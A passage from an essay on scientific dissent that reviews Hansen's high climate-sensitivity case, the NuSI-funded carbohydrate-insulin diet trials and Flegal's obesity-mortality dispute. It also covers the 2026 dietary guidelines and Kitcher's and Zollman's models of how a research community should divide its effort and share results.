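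In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) blames the missing replies on the lawsuit, which led to "a suspension of our work". That explains some of the delay, but in September 2025 the group had promised to carry on privately. In November 2026 Dessler wrote that a member of the group had told him a revised report existed. He said scientists would dismiss it as a sham unless it came with a point-by-point response that an independent editor had checked.

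Other dissenters have gained official positions, as they did in nutrition when the same administration rewrote the national dietary guidelines in 2026. Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who left the University of Alabama and calls himself a "professor in exile", now heads the program that produces the National Climate Assessment. Waldman (2026) reports in *The administration has a new climate change office* that he has been asking on social media for ideas for the next assessment. Some of the scientists whom the White House dismissed have decided to continue their work outside the government, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). Supporters of the consensus in the United States are therefore now running a rival program.

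In August 2026 Wielicki's program proposed to amend the previous assessment, from 2023. The dissenters have a better case here. SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) notes that the proposal concerns how that assessment treated worst-case scenarios, and that it came after UN scientists had said one such scenario was not plausible. Pielke had argued for years that the highest-emission scenario in common use assumed an absurd amount of coal, and Zeke Hausfather, a Berkeley Earth scientist who is not a dissenter, had argued the same. Their argument gained acceptance slowly, mostly through published papers and without government help. Former leaders of the program replied in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) that the assessment was written in the open, through several rounds of public review, and that nobody had told its authors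 which science to consider.

### Hansen's case that the consensus is too low

James Hansen dissents in the opposite direction, arguing in recent papers that the IPCC has underestimated the danger of global warming. He ran NASA's climate institute in New York for three decades and told the US Senate in 1988 that warming had begun. In 2013 he retired from NASA to campaign and support lawsuits against the government, and he kept publishing from Columbia University.

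In 2023 Hansen and his colleagues estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, rather than the IPCC's 3°C. They relied largely on evidence from the last ice age. Scientists know fairly well how much less greenhouse gas there was then and how far the ice sheets spread, so the colder the planet was, the more sensitive its climate must be. Hansen's team used recent studies that estimate lower ice age temperatures than older studies did.

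A sensitivity that high ought to have produced more warming by now. Hansen attributes the shortfall to sulfur pollution from burning coal and oil, which forms tiny particles called aerosols that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Warming to date depends on both the sensitivity and how much aerosol cooling offsets the warming from greenhouse gases, so the same temperature record fits either a modest sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling or a high sensitivity with strong cooling. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, say they are more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially above 3°C and that the IPCC has also underestimated aerosol cooling.

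They attribute the error to the IPCC's relying too much on global climate models. Curry made the same complaint to Waldman in 2017 but drew the opposite conclusion. If the models are unreliable, the true value could be higher or lower than their estimates, so a dissenter needs other evidence to say which. Hansen offers evidence from the ice age and from satellite measurements of the energy the Earth absorbs and emits, whereas Curry mostly argued that nobody knew.

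Hansen's theory also implies that warming should speed up as countries clean up their air, because the pollution they remove has a cooling effect. In 2020 new international rules cut the sulfur allowed in most ships' fuel by more than 80%. Hansen's team forecast that warming would rise from 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010 to at least 0.27°C per decade after 2010.

Mainstream scientists criticized Hansen, but more politely than they had criticized Curry. Inside Climate News' *New Research Led by James Hansen Documents Global Warming Acceleration* describes critics who generally respect his work. Kopp said Hansen was "just flat wrong" to assume that polar ice loss was already growing exponentially. Mann pointed to a 2024 analysis that could not yet detect any acceleration in the temperature record. The IPCC's spokesman said the panel doesn't comment on individual studies. Hansen was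 no more polite than his critics, telling Salon (*A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted*, 2025) that he preferred not to spend much time on "scientific illogic".

Hansen named a test in advance. Global temperature usually jumps during an El Niño, when the tropical Pacific releases heat, and falls back afterward. Climate Code Red (2025) quotes his "acid" test: the world had cooled by more than 0.3°C after the El Niño of 1997–98 and by more than 0.2°C after that of 2015–16, but he expected 2025 to stay close to the record set in 2024. By the European Union's Copernicus data, 2025 was 1.47°C above preindustrial levels and 0.13°C cooler than 2024, a smaller drop than after the earlier two, as he had predicted. But the test was weak, because the 2023–24 El Niño was moderate by Hansen's own account, so temperatures had less far to fall than after the big one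 of 1997–98.

Since then the evidence for faster warming has improved. In 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf published *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, which RealClimate (2026), a blog by working climate scientists, cited as part of "some evidence for acceleration". A much larger El Niño followed, and by August it was already the strongest in the modern record, according to Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) in *Super-Duper El Nino and the Bigger Problem*. November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the preindustrial average, the first month in the record to reach 2°C. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, attributes this to the El Niño combined with accelerating warming. A few weeks earlier he had given 2026 a 67% chance of becoming the warmest year yet. The newsletter he writes with Dessler also published an article titled *Why Hansen may end up being right about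 2026*.

The field has moved some way toward Hansen on the speed of warming, but he has not won the argument about sensitivity. Even if the IPCC's estimate of 3°C is about right, warming could speed up because the air is cleaner or because clouds are changing for some other reason. A single month at the height of a record El Niño can't distinguish between these explanations. Keating (2026), in *‘Simply staggering’*, reports that the El Niño should peak around the end of 2026 and push temperatures to a new record in 2027. The years after it fades will be a fairer version of Hansen's test than 2025 was, because this El Niño is at least as strong as the one in 1997–98.

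## How did dissenters in nutrition science fare, and what did their own trials show?

In 2012, two outspoken critics of mainstream dietary advice raised about $40 million for experiments of a kind climate scientists can't run. They gave some of the money to scientists who expected to prove them wrong. Two of their three main trials produced results they didn't want. The third favored them, but its result depends on a disputed calculation, and neither side has changed its mind.

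### Fat, sugar and heart disease

In the 1950s heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States. Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, blamed saturated fat, the main kind in butter, cheese and fatty meat, because it raises blood cholesterol. The American Heart Association adopted much of his view in 1961. In 1977 a Senate committee under George McGovern urged all Americans to eat less fat and more starchy food, and the first federal dietary guidelines followed in 1980.

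John Yudkin, a professor of nutrition in London, blamed sugar for heart disease. Countries that ate a lot of fat tended to eat a lot of sugar too, so comparing countries couldn't show which did the harm. Keys attacked Yudkin's evidence scornfully but not unfairly, since other researchers who compared heart patients with healthy people didn't find the large difference in sugar intake that Yudkin had. But a sugar industry group also paid, without public acknowledgment, for a 1967 review in which Harvard nutritionists played down the case against sugar.

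Edward Ahrens, who studied blood fats at Rockefeller University, had a narrower objection. He agreed that saturated fat raises cholesterol, but he had found that high-carbohydrate diets raise other fats in many patients' blood. He argued that it was too early to recommend a national change of diet because nobody had shown that it would prevent heart attacks.

Later research mostly supported Keys on saturated fat. People who replace it with vegetable oils seem to have fewer heart attacks, but those who replace it with sugar and white flour benefit little. So Ahrens was right to worry about telling people to eat less fat without saying clearly what to eat instead.

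### Why diet is hard to test

In many of the largest nutrition studies, researchers ask people what they eat and then wait to see who falls ill. People misremember their meals and leave out snacks. Hall, Guo and Speakman (2019), in *Do low-carbohydrate diets increase energy expenditure?*, called such reports "essentially worthless" for comparing calories eaten with calories burned. People who eat less red meat may also smoke less and exercise more, so researchers can't be sure that the meat caused the difference in health.

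A trial that assigns diets at random avoids the second problem, but heart disease takes decades to develop and few people will follow a prescribed diet for that long. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial that began in the 1990s, asked thousands of women to cut fat to 20% of their calories. After six years they were still getting about 29% from fat, and they had no clear advantage in heart disease over the women who ate as they pleased. If opponents of low-fat diets called that a failure, supporters could answer that the women had never really followed one.

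Researchers can fully control what people eat only by keeping them in a hospital ward. This is so expensive that most such studies last a few weeks, and researchers then have to guess at the long-term effects.

### A rival program that hired its opponents

Gary Taubes, a science journalist, wrote about this weak evidence. In a 2002 magazine article and a later book, *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, he argued that carbohydrates make people fat. He had no training in nutrition, but some scientists shared his view, including David Ludwig, a Harvard professor who treats obesity.

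Their idea is called the carbohydrate-insulin model. Eating carbohydrate, especially sugar and refined starch, raises insulin, a hormone that makes fat cells take in and store fuel. According to the model, this leaves too little fuel for the rest of the body, so the person gets hungrier and burns fewer calories. In this account, overeating is partly a result of getting fatter. Most obesity researchers think people gain fat because they eat more calories than they burn, and that it matters little whether those calories come from carbohydrate or fat.

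Taubes and Peter Attia, a physician who had lost weight by cutting carbohydrates, founded the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) to test the model. John Arnold, a former natural gas trader, had written to Taubes in 2011 offering to help. WIRED's *The Struggles of a $40 Million Nutrition Science Crusade* reports that his and his wife's foundation gave $4.7 million in May 2012 and promised another $35.5 million the next year. NuSI hoped its research would help cut American obesity by more than half, and diabetes by three-quarters, by 2025.

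The founders recruited Kevin Hall of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose mathematical models predicted that cutting carbohydrates would barely change the calories people burn. Hall accepted on the understanding that NuSI would have no control over what he published. Stephan Guyenet, a neuroscientist who writes about obesity, endorsed NuSI for the same reason, though he worried about giving so much influence to a journalist who was "very attached to his ideas".

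### The study of 17 men

Hall's team admitted 17 overweight or obese men to metabolic wards, where staff controlled every meal. The men got half their calories from carbohydrate for four weeks, then ate a ketogenic diet for four more, with 5% of calories from carbohydrate and 80% from fat. Total calories and protein stayed the same. NuSI hired Jeff Volek, a well-known advocate of low-carbohydrate eating, to design the menus.

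If the carbohydrate-insulin model was right, the men should have burned more calories and lost more fat on the ketogenic diet. They spent two days each week in sealed chambers, where researchers measured the gases they breathed to calculate how many calories they burned. The team had registered its plan beforehand and set 150 calories a day as the smallest increase that would matter.

Hall, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet*, reported that energy expenditure in the chambers rose by an average of 57 calories a day and fat loss slowed after the switch to the ketogenic diet. The team's main planned comparison used only the last two chamber days on each diet. Hall (2019), in *Mystery or method?*, points out that the difference in that comparison was just 33 calories and could easily have been chance.

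A second method gave a larger increase of 151 calories. In this method, a person drinks water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only as water, while the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide, so the difference shows how much carbon dioxide the person has produced. To turn that into calories, researchers need the respiratory quotient (RQ), which is the carbon dioxide a person produces divided by the oxygen used. It is about 1 for someone burning only carbohydrate and 0.7 for someone burning only fat. By a standard formula,

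calories burned ≈ liters of carbon dioxide × (3.94/RQ + 1.11)

The same amount of carbon dioxide therefore corresponds to more calories if the person is burning fat. Much of the later argument was about which RQ value to use.

Taubes told WIRED that the pilot had failed. The men were supposed to hold their weight steady on the first diet, but they lost weight before they had cut any carbohydrate. The pilot also had no comparison group, and every man ate the diets in the same order, so the team couldn't separate the effects of diet and time. These weaknesses were real, but NuSI had approved the design, and everyone involved knew from the start that the pilot would have no comparison group.

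Hall, too, overstated his case when he told reporters that this pilot and an earlier study of his "basically falsify" the model. The result counts against a large effect on calories burned, at least over four weeks. It isn't evidence about hunger, because the men couldn't choose how much to eat.

Hall's team had posted its data online, so Mark Friedman, who worked for NuSI, could reanalyze it with Appel. *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (Friedman and Appel, 2019) separated the chamber days from the ward days. On the ward days they found an increase of 203 calories, or 283 if they included one man whose data Hall's team had excluded.

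Hall replied that they had used the wrong RQ for the ward days. With his correction, the increase was 185 calories and no longer statistically significant. It fell to 59 calories when he also excluded two men who had apparently burned far more than they ate without losing weight, which he considered physically impossible. Friedman and Appel argued that one of them had lost half a kilogram, while Hall said the man's daily weights showed a slight upward trend. The conclusion depended so much on one or two men that a larger trial would be more useful than another analysis, and NuSI and Hall had been planning one.

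### Who controlled the research?

The partnership had broken down by the time the pilot appeared in print. Hall presented the results to NuSI in September 2014, and NuSI responded with long criticisms. In April 2015 the researchers emailed NuSI asking it to restore their academic freedom. Taubes says NuSI kept to its contracts and never threatened that freedom.

The sharpest quarrel was over a summary of the results that the researchers had submitted to an American Diabetes Association meeting. NuSI asked them to withdraw it, and they did. Guyenet first presented this as plain interference, but he published a correction after talking to Attia and Hall. According to the correction, the contract required the researchers to show NuSI such summaries two weeks in advance. They hadn't done so, and Hall said he hadn't known about the clause. Guyenet still found it odd that NuSI enforced the rule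 and so kept unwelcome data out of a major meeting.

Attia defended NuSI's involvement as an attempt at adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together on terms agreed beforehand. Guyenet thought this was a good idea in general but not a fair description of what had happened. Hall had joined on the promise that NuSI would stay out of the research, and NuSI proposed the new arrangement only after seeing a result it disliked. If both sides had agreed to joint control in 2012, Taubes could have insisted on a comparison group before anyone spent $5 million.

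Attia resigned at the end of 2015, and Hall left the project in January 2016. That summer the Arnold Foundation decided not to fund the larger study, and eventually ended its support about $14 million short of its pledge. Guyenet first blamed NuSI's collapse on ideology, but he came to think losing Attia, its best fundraiser, was a key reason. He also withdrew his charge that the executives had set their own high salaries, because a board committee had set them. NuSI formally closed on December 31, 2021, as Taubes (2021) announced on his website.

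The foundation continued to pursue the question, inviting proposals from other researchers and giving Ludwig $12 million for the kind of study Hall's group had been planning. Ludwig told WIRED that NuSI had left him fully independent on his earlier trial, so not all of its projects involved a conflict like the one with Hall's group.

### Six hundred dieters at Stanford

The largest trial tested something closer to ordinary dieting. In *Effect of Low-Fat Vs Low-Carbohydrate Diet on 12-Month Weight Loss*, Gardner, Trepanowski and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 609 overweight or obese adults to a low-fat or low-carbohydrate diet for a year. NuSI shared the cost with the NIH. *Proteomic profiles before and during weight loss*, a later paper on the same volunteers, describes the 22 group sessions at which health educators taught them to follow their diets. The volunteers were not told to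 count calories, but to cut fat or carbohydrate to 20 grams a day for the first eight weeks, then add it back until they reached the lowest level they thought they could keep up for good.

The low-fat group lost 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Christopher Gardner also tested whether some people are better suited to one diet than the other. Earlier research had suggested that people who release a lot of insulin after eating sugar might do better on a low-carbohydrate diet, and that certain genes might matter. Neither insulin release nor the genes predicted who would succeed on which diet. *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss*, a review of this research, describes the trial as the most robust test of the insulin hypothesis.

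Guyenet (2018) thought the result was strong evidence against the carbohydrate-insulin model, partly because Gardner's team had named its main outcomes in advance and couldn't choose a more favorable one later. Supporters of the model noted that the educators had told both groups to avoid sugar and refined grains. The low-fat dieters cut their sugar by a third, so both groups may have lowered their insulin.

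*Evidence for the carbohydrate–insulin model in a reanalysis of the Diet Intervention* (2023) takes that argument further, finding that people who reported eating less carbohydrate and sugar lost more weight. But they had chosen how strictly to diet, and more determined dieters may have cut both sugar and calories. The reanalysis is therefore weaker evidence than the original comparison, which assigned diets at random. Gardner's trial is still not a good test of what happens to people who eat a lot of white bread and sugar, because neither group did.

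Some of the opponents agree more than their arguments suggest. Harvard's nutrition website, The Nutrition Source, reports in *Effects of varying amounts of carbohydrate on metabolism after weight loss* that Ludwig and several other experts think most people can stay healthy on a wide range of fat-to-carbohydrate ratios if they choose good sources of both.

### The trial that favored the model

*Effects of a low carbohydrate diet on energy expenditure during weight loss* (Ebbeling, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) reported the result that NuSI's founders had hoped for. Ludwig and Cara Ebbeling of Boston Children's Hospital led the trial. Volunteers first dieted until they had lost about 12% of their weight. The researchers then randomly assigned 164 of them to diets with 20%, 40% or 60% of calories from carbohydrate. For 20 weeks the researchers supplied all the food and adjusted portions to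 keep each person's weight steady.

Dieters usually burn fewer calories after losing weight, which makes the weight easier to regain. People on the low-carbohydrate diet burned 209 more calories a day than people on the high-carbohydrate diet. The difference was 308 calories among the third of volunteers who had released the most insulin in a test before the trial. Ebbeling and Ludwig estimated that if the 209-calorie difference lasted, a typical heavy 30-year-old man could lose about 10 kilograms in three years.

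Hall noticed that the researchers had changed the plan they had publicly registered for the trial. They had planned to compare each person's calorie burning with its level before the initial weight loss, but in the published paper they used the level after it. Hall, Guo and Speakman downloaded the data the researchers had posted online and recalculated the difference in several ways.

| How the difference was calculated | Extra calories a day on the low-carbohydrate diet | Statistically significant? |
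|---|---|---|
| Change since the end of the initial weight loss (as published) | 209 | Yes |
| Change since before the weight loss (as first registered) | 116 | No |
| Level at the end of the trial, with no starting point | 224 | Yes |
| As published, but with RQs closer together | About 100 | No |

Ludwig, Lakin and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific discourse in the era of open science*, replied that the registered plan contained a mistake from an earlier study with a different design. They had corrected it before they knew which results belonged to which diet, and had disclosed the change in the paper. They added that a starting point four months before the diets were assigned is less precise, because people respond differently to losing weight. Their reply seems sound, particularly since Hall's own calculation with no starting point gave about the same result as theirs.

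The argument over RQ is harder to dismiss. Ebbeling and Ludwig calculated it from the food they supplied, which gave about 0.90 for the high-carbohydrate diet and 0.79 for the low. By the formula above, a liter of carbon dioxide represents 11% more calories on the low-carbohydrate diet. If the volunteers also ate other food, their real RQs were probably closer together. If they were 0.88 and 0.81, the difference in calories per liter would be only 7%, which would halve the effect. The volunteers' recorded food contained about 460 fewer calories a day than they seemed to burn, so Hall suspected that many were eating food they hadn't reported.

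Ludwig's group answered that both measurements are imprecise, and that Hall's own ward study of processed food had a gap of 382 calories on one diet even though staff watched every meal. They calculated that among people who kept their weight steady, the effect would stay significant even if half their food came from outside the study. They also accepted that the trial needed repeating. Until then, the result is decent evidence of an effect on calories burned, though its size is uncertain.

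### Why the founders weren't persuaded

Taubes could give a reason for doubting each unfavorable trial, and Ludwig's result gave him positive evidence. He did consider that he might be wrong, telling WIRED "Maybe I'm a quack" and adding that all quacks are sure they're right. The dispute was hard to settle partly because the carbohydrate-insulin model makes several claims, about hunger, fat storage and calories burned. Its supporters had never said which result would make them give it up, though Hall's team had at least set a threshold for one of those claims.

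The critics also turned out to be right about a later study of Hall's. In 2021 he reported that 20 volunteers ate 689 fewer calories a day on a low-fat diet than on a ketogenic one, the opposite of what he thought the model predicted. Each person ate both diets for two weeks, with no break between them. Hall later reanalyzed the data and found that the order of the diets made a large difference. Taubes (2025), in *NIH Has A Nutrition Problem (Part 2)*, points out that in the first two weeks, before anyone switched, people ate slightly less on the ketogenic diet. Only after the switch did people on the low-fat diet eat less, by about 1,600 calories a day, than those on the ketogenic diet.

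Hall published the problem but kept his conclusion, while Taubes thinks he should have retracted the paper. Taubes's objection to the causal claim has some merit, but two weeks of data from ten people on each diet do little to show that his own side is right. Each camp has been better at finding the other's errors than its own. Because both posted their data, anyone can check who is right.

### Flegal and the overweight

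Katherine Flegal was a senior scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where she worked for almost 30 years. Unlike Taubes, she hadn't set out to challenge anyone. In 2004 other CDC researchers, including the agency's director, estimated how many Americans die each year from being overweight or obese. Their corrected figure was 365,000. The next year Flegal and three colleagues published an estimate of 112,000 deaths from obesity, using newer surveys and a method that adjusted properly for age and smoking. They also found that people who were overweight but not obese, with a body mass index between 25 and 30, died at a slightly lower rate than people of normal weight.

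The CDC accepted Flegal's obesity estimate within a month, even though it contradicted the director's, and gave her paper its highest science award in 2006. Her trouble came mainly from Harvard's school of public health. In *The obesity wars and the education of a researcher*, Flegal (2021) recalls that Walter Willett, the school's best-known nutrition researcher, had often spoken to reporters before she did. He called the paper "really naive, deeply flawed and seriously misleading", and the school held a symposium to criticize it. A postdoctoral researcher there wrote on a blog that the CDC had retracted her numbers and demoted her. He apologized and deleted the post when she told him that neither was true.

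In 2013 Flegal and her colleagues combined 97 studies of nearly three million people and again found slightly lower mortality among the overweight. Willett told the BBC that the study was "an even greater pile of rubbish", and he wrote to the director of the CDC about the damage he thought it had done. The editors of *Nature* criticized his behavior. Flegal's memoir gives only her side, but many of the attacks were public and she cites them.

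Willett also had a serious scientific objection. Smokers tend to be thin and to die early, and many diseases cause weight loss years before they kill. Some people in a normal-weight group are thin because they smoke or are ill, which makes being overweight look safer than it is. Willett would study only people who have never smoked and have no known disease, and ignore deaths in the first few years of follow-up. In 2016 a large international team that included his Harvard colleague Frank Hu did this with data from 239 studies and found higher mortality among overweight people than among people of normal weight.

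Flegal replied that the 2004 estimate, which her critics preferred, hadn't excluded sick people or smokers either, so the objection couldn't explain why her number was lower. She and her colleagues also tested several of the proposed corrections on their own data and found that the corrections made little difference. She criticized the 2016 team for combining studies without systematically searching for all the relevant ones. Excluding smokers and sick people also discards much of the data, and the people who remain may differ from everyone else in other ways.

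Flegal clearly won the argument over how many deaths obesity causes. Her finding about overweight people has also held up as a description of the whole population, and Hu himself helped write 2013 medical guidelines that rated the evidence for it as moderate. That finding doesn't settle whether a few extra pounds are harmless, and Willett may be right that they aren't. His attacks pushed her group to publish several useful checks of its methods, but his insults added nothing to those checks and may have scared other researchers away from the subject.

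### Hall leaves the NIH

Flegal's agency had backed her against its own director. Hall took early retirement from the NIH in April 2025, after 21 years there, because he had decided he could no longer count on that kind of independence.

Hall had become famous for a 2019 trial in which people ate about 500 more calories a day when their meals consisted of ultra-processed food, industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. regarded such food as a main cause of chronic disease, and his department cited Hall's work. Officials had also been calling the food addictive, but in early 2025 Hall's group published a brain-scan study in which ultra-processed milkshakes did not, on average, cause the large surge of dopamine that addictive drugs do.

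Hall said the department stopped him from speaking freely to a *New York Times* reporter about the study and altered his written answers. He also said officials had objected to a passage on health equity in a review he was helping to write, so he took his name off the review. The department denied censoring him. Hall asked the NIH's leaders whether he would be free to do unbiased research in future, got no reply, and left.

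It was the second time he had quit because he thought a sponsor was interfering with his results. The sponsor in 2016 had opposed his views, but the one in 2025 shared many of them. He kept his government job when he left NuSI, but leaving the NIH meant giving up his laboratory and the ward where he ran his trials.

### The 2026 dietary guidelines

Kennedy's department and the Department of Agriculture published new national dietary guidelines in January 2026. An advisory committee of 20 scientists, including Gardner, had reviewed the evidence in 2023 and 2024, holding public meetings and taking comments. It had advised Americans to get more of their protein from beans, peas and lentils, to eat less red and processed meat, and to choose low-fat dairy and vegetable oils.

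The departments set aside more than half of the committee's recommendations, complaining that it had let concerns about health equity shape its work. They relied instead on a new review by a smaller group of nutrition scientists, including the protein researchers Donald Layman and Heather Leidy. Several reviewers had received money from the beef or dairy industry. As with the Climate Working Group, officials chose the reviewers, and the public had no chance to comment before the review came out. The reviewers had relevant expertise, and industry funding is common in nutrition research, so their conclusions could still be right, but readers had less reason to trust that anyone had tested those conclusions.

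The final guidelines gave critics of the old advice much of what they wanted. They recommended full-fat dairy and more protein, including red meat, and listed butter and beef tallow as cooking options. They also noted that a lower-carbohydrate diet may help some people with chronic diseases. They advised avoiding highly processed food, although the committee had found the evidence too limited for a recommendation. Gardner publicly objected to the prominence of red meat.

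The guidelines kept some of the consensus advice, including eating fruit, vegetables and whole grains and limiting saturated fat to 10% of calories, or about 22 grams a day for someone who eats 2,000 calories. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, so a person who followed the new advice on dairy and cooking fat would have almost none of that limit left for red meat.

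## What do models and large studies say about how dissent survives?

Case histories can't show how much dissent a field needs, because nobody can rerun the history of geology with twice as many supporters of continental drift. Philosophers have studied the question with simplified models of science, in which they can change one thing at a time. The models give good reasons to keep a minority view going for a while, mostly when the problem is hard. Economists and sociologists have looked for patterns across hundreds or thousands of real scientists. Their results suggest that outsiders avoid fields with a dominant figure, and that employers strongly influence whether a scientist under attack keeps speaking.

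### Why a field should split its effort

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and the community has not found the structure because in this story only model building could have revealed it.

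Each chemist chose sensibly, but between them they put everything on one bet. To find a better division, Kitcher supposed that a method has some maximum chance of success, *p*, which it approaches as more people work on it. With *n* people, the chance is

*p* × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

where *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The first few add the most. If *N* people are available and at most one of the two methods will work, the number who should use the more promising method is

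*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the chance of success is at most 50% for X-rays and 30% for model building, and *k* is 0.2. The formula gives 11.3, so about 11 chemists should use X-rays and nine should build models.

| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 19 | 1 | 54.3% |
| 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
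| 11 | 9 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 69.2% |

A twentieth chemist adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance that X-rays succeed, but as the first dissenter, the same chemist would add 5.4 points to the chance that model building succeeds. This doesn't justify every minority view. If model building had less than about a 1% chance of success at best, all 20 chemists should stay with X-rays.

A chemist who always picks the most promising method will never switch, but Kitcher noticed that a selfish chemist might. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. The first chemist to switch raises their own chance of winning from about 2.5% to 5.4%. Others follow until switching no longer improves their chances, which in this example happens when 14 are using X-rays and six are building models. Even if ambition is their only motive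 for switching, the group ends up within two percentage points of the best possible result. Kitcher thought perseverance and personal or national loyalties could have a similar effect.

Ambition works less well if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose model building needs eight people to reach its full 30% chance of success, and the first one or two achieve very little. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, if one chemist leaves the X-ray group, that chemist's chance of a prize falls from 2.5% to 1.3%, but if three leave together, each has a 3.2% chance. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy can be useful, because a laboratory director can move a whole team at once. By the same reasoning, a donor who pays for an institute, as Lazaridis did in Waterloo, can do more for an unpopular idea than one who spreads the money among isolated individuals.

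Kitcher's real-life example was du Toit, who kept working on continental drift despite the geophysicists' objections. Kitcher thought geology was better off for this, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. In *Consensus in Science*, Solomon (2001) went further and argued that science often progresses without consensus.

The chemists in the model know many things that real scientists don't, including each method's chances and how many colleagues are using it. Kitcher defended this as the usual kind of idealization. But Michael Weisberg reports in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behavior. Their alternative treats research as exploration of an unknown landscape. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that Weisberg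 and Muldoon made errors and did not show any need to divide the work. So Kitcher's formula explains why dividing scientists among methods can help, but a funding agency could not use it to decide how many string theorists to hire.

### How a well-connected field can drop the right idea

In Kitcher's model, the chemists learn nothing until one of them succeeds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted a model by two economists to study what happens when researchers see one another's results along the way. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model using doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. The old drug works half the time. The new one works slightly more or less often, and nobody knows which.

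1. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50% confident give the new drug to their next batch of patients, and the others give the old one.
3. Doctors look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and adjust their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
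4. They repeat this until they have all gone back to the old drug or are all practically certain that the new one is better.

Doctors learn about the new drug only if someone prescribes it. Suppose it works 55% of the time, and the doctors think the true figure is either 55% or 45%. If 100 patients take it, there is about a 13% chance that it will cure fewer than 50.

Suppose two doctors are each 80% confident in the new drug. One cures 46 patients out of 100 and the other cures 50. By Bayes's rule, 46 cures lower confidence from 80% to 45%, while 50 cures leave it unchanged. If the doctors share their results, both drop to 45% and return to the old drug. If nobody else is prescribing the new one, no more evidence about it will come in, so the group will never return to it. If they don't share results, the doctor who cured 50 stays at 80% and keeps prescribing the new drug, and later successes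 may persuade the others to try it again.

Zollman simulated groups of three to ten people, connected either in a ring, where each person hears from two neighbors, or in a network where everyone hears from everyone. He also tried every possible network of six people. Better-connected groups reached agreement faster but settled on the worse option more often. Very firm initial opinions protected groups from this error much as having fewer connections did, but groups with both often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

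He had a real case in mind. Since 1875 some researchers had suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a common stain that shows the relevant species poorly. His study convinced most researchers to give up on bacteria for two decades and work on stomach acid instead. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities fined him. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea and won the Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Palmer's honest mistake was enough to mislead the field, without anyone behaving badly, because so many researchers read his study.

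### Does isolation help only on hard problems?

In Zollman's original simulations, the better option worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. Even in 1,000 trials, the better option will have fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, so the results give very little evidence about which option is better.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the same model with easier problems and larger groups. With ten people and a success rate of 51%, the ring was right less than 2% more often than the fully connected group. At 52.5%, the advantage disappeared. Isolation helped larger groups little, even at 50.1%. With 100 people, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

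More data explains most of this. If five doctors each give the drug with the 55% recovery rate to 100 patients and pool their results, there is only about a 1% chance that fewer than half of the patients recover, compared with 13% for a doctor working alone.

Rosenstock and colleagues also found it odd to recommend sharing less data when data are scarce. They would rather have a few stubborn or curious people keep testing the unpopular option, or make everyone wait for more evidence before deciding. Both approaches let everyone see all the results. This seems right, and work they cite by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner gives another reason to keep results shared. When some members of a group were only trying to push their own view, well-connected groups coped better. Isolation is therefore probably more dangerous in a field with industry money, such as nutrition, than it was in geology.

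Zollman (2025) now also stresses, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that a variety of approaches helps on hard problems but has little value on easy ones. Several laboratory experiments support the basic idea. Groups of volunteers searching for the best solution to a puzzle sometimes did better when they saw less of each other's work. According to Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many remedies, from stubbornness to garbled messages, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a time.

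A field also has to settle its disagreements. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever preserves alternative theories can also delay a field's agreement on one that works. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, in *Experimentation in Networks*, found in a related model that people in sparse networks eventually learn the truth, but that people with a moderate number of connections are better off overall.

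Zollman points out that everyone benefits when someone tests the unpopular option, but only the person testing it bears the burden, so ambitious researchers will tend to leave it to somebody else. Stubborn people test it anyway, but someone stubborn enough to persist through a run of bad luck may also persist against good evidence, as Carey did with the expanding Earth.

### What silence costs a group

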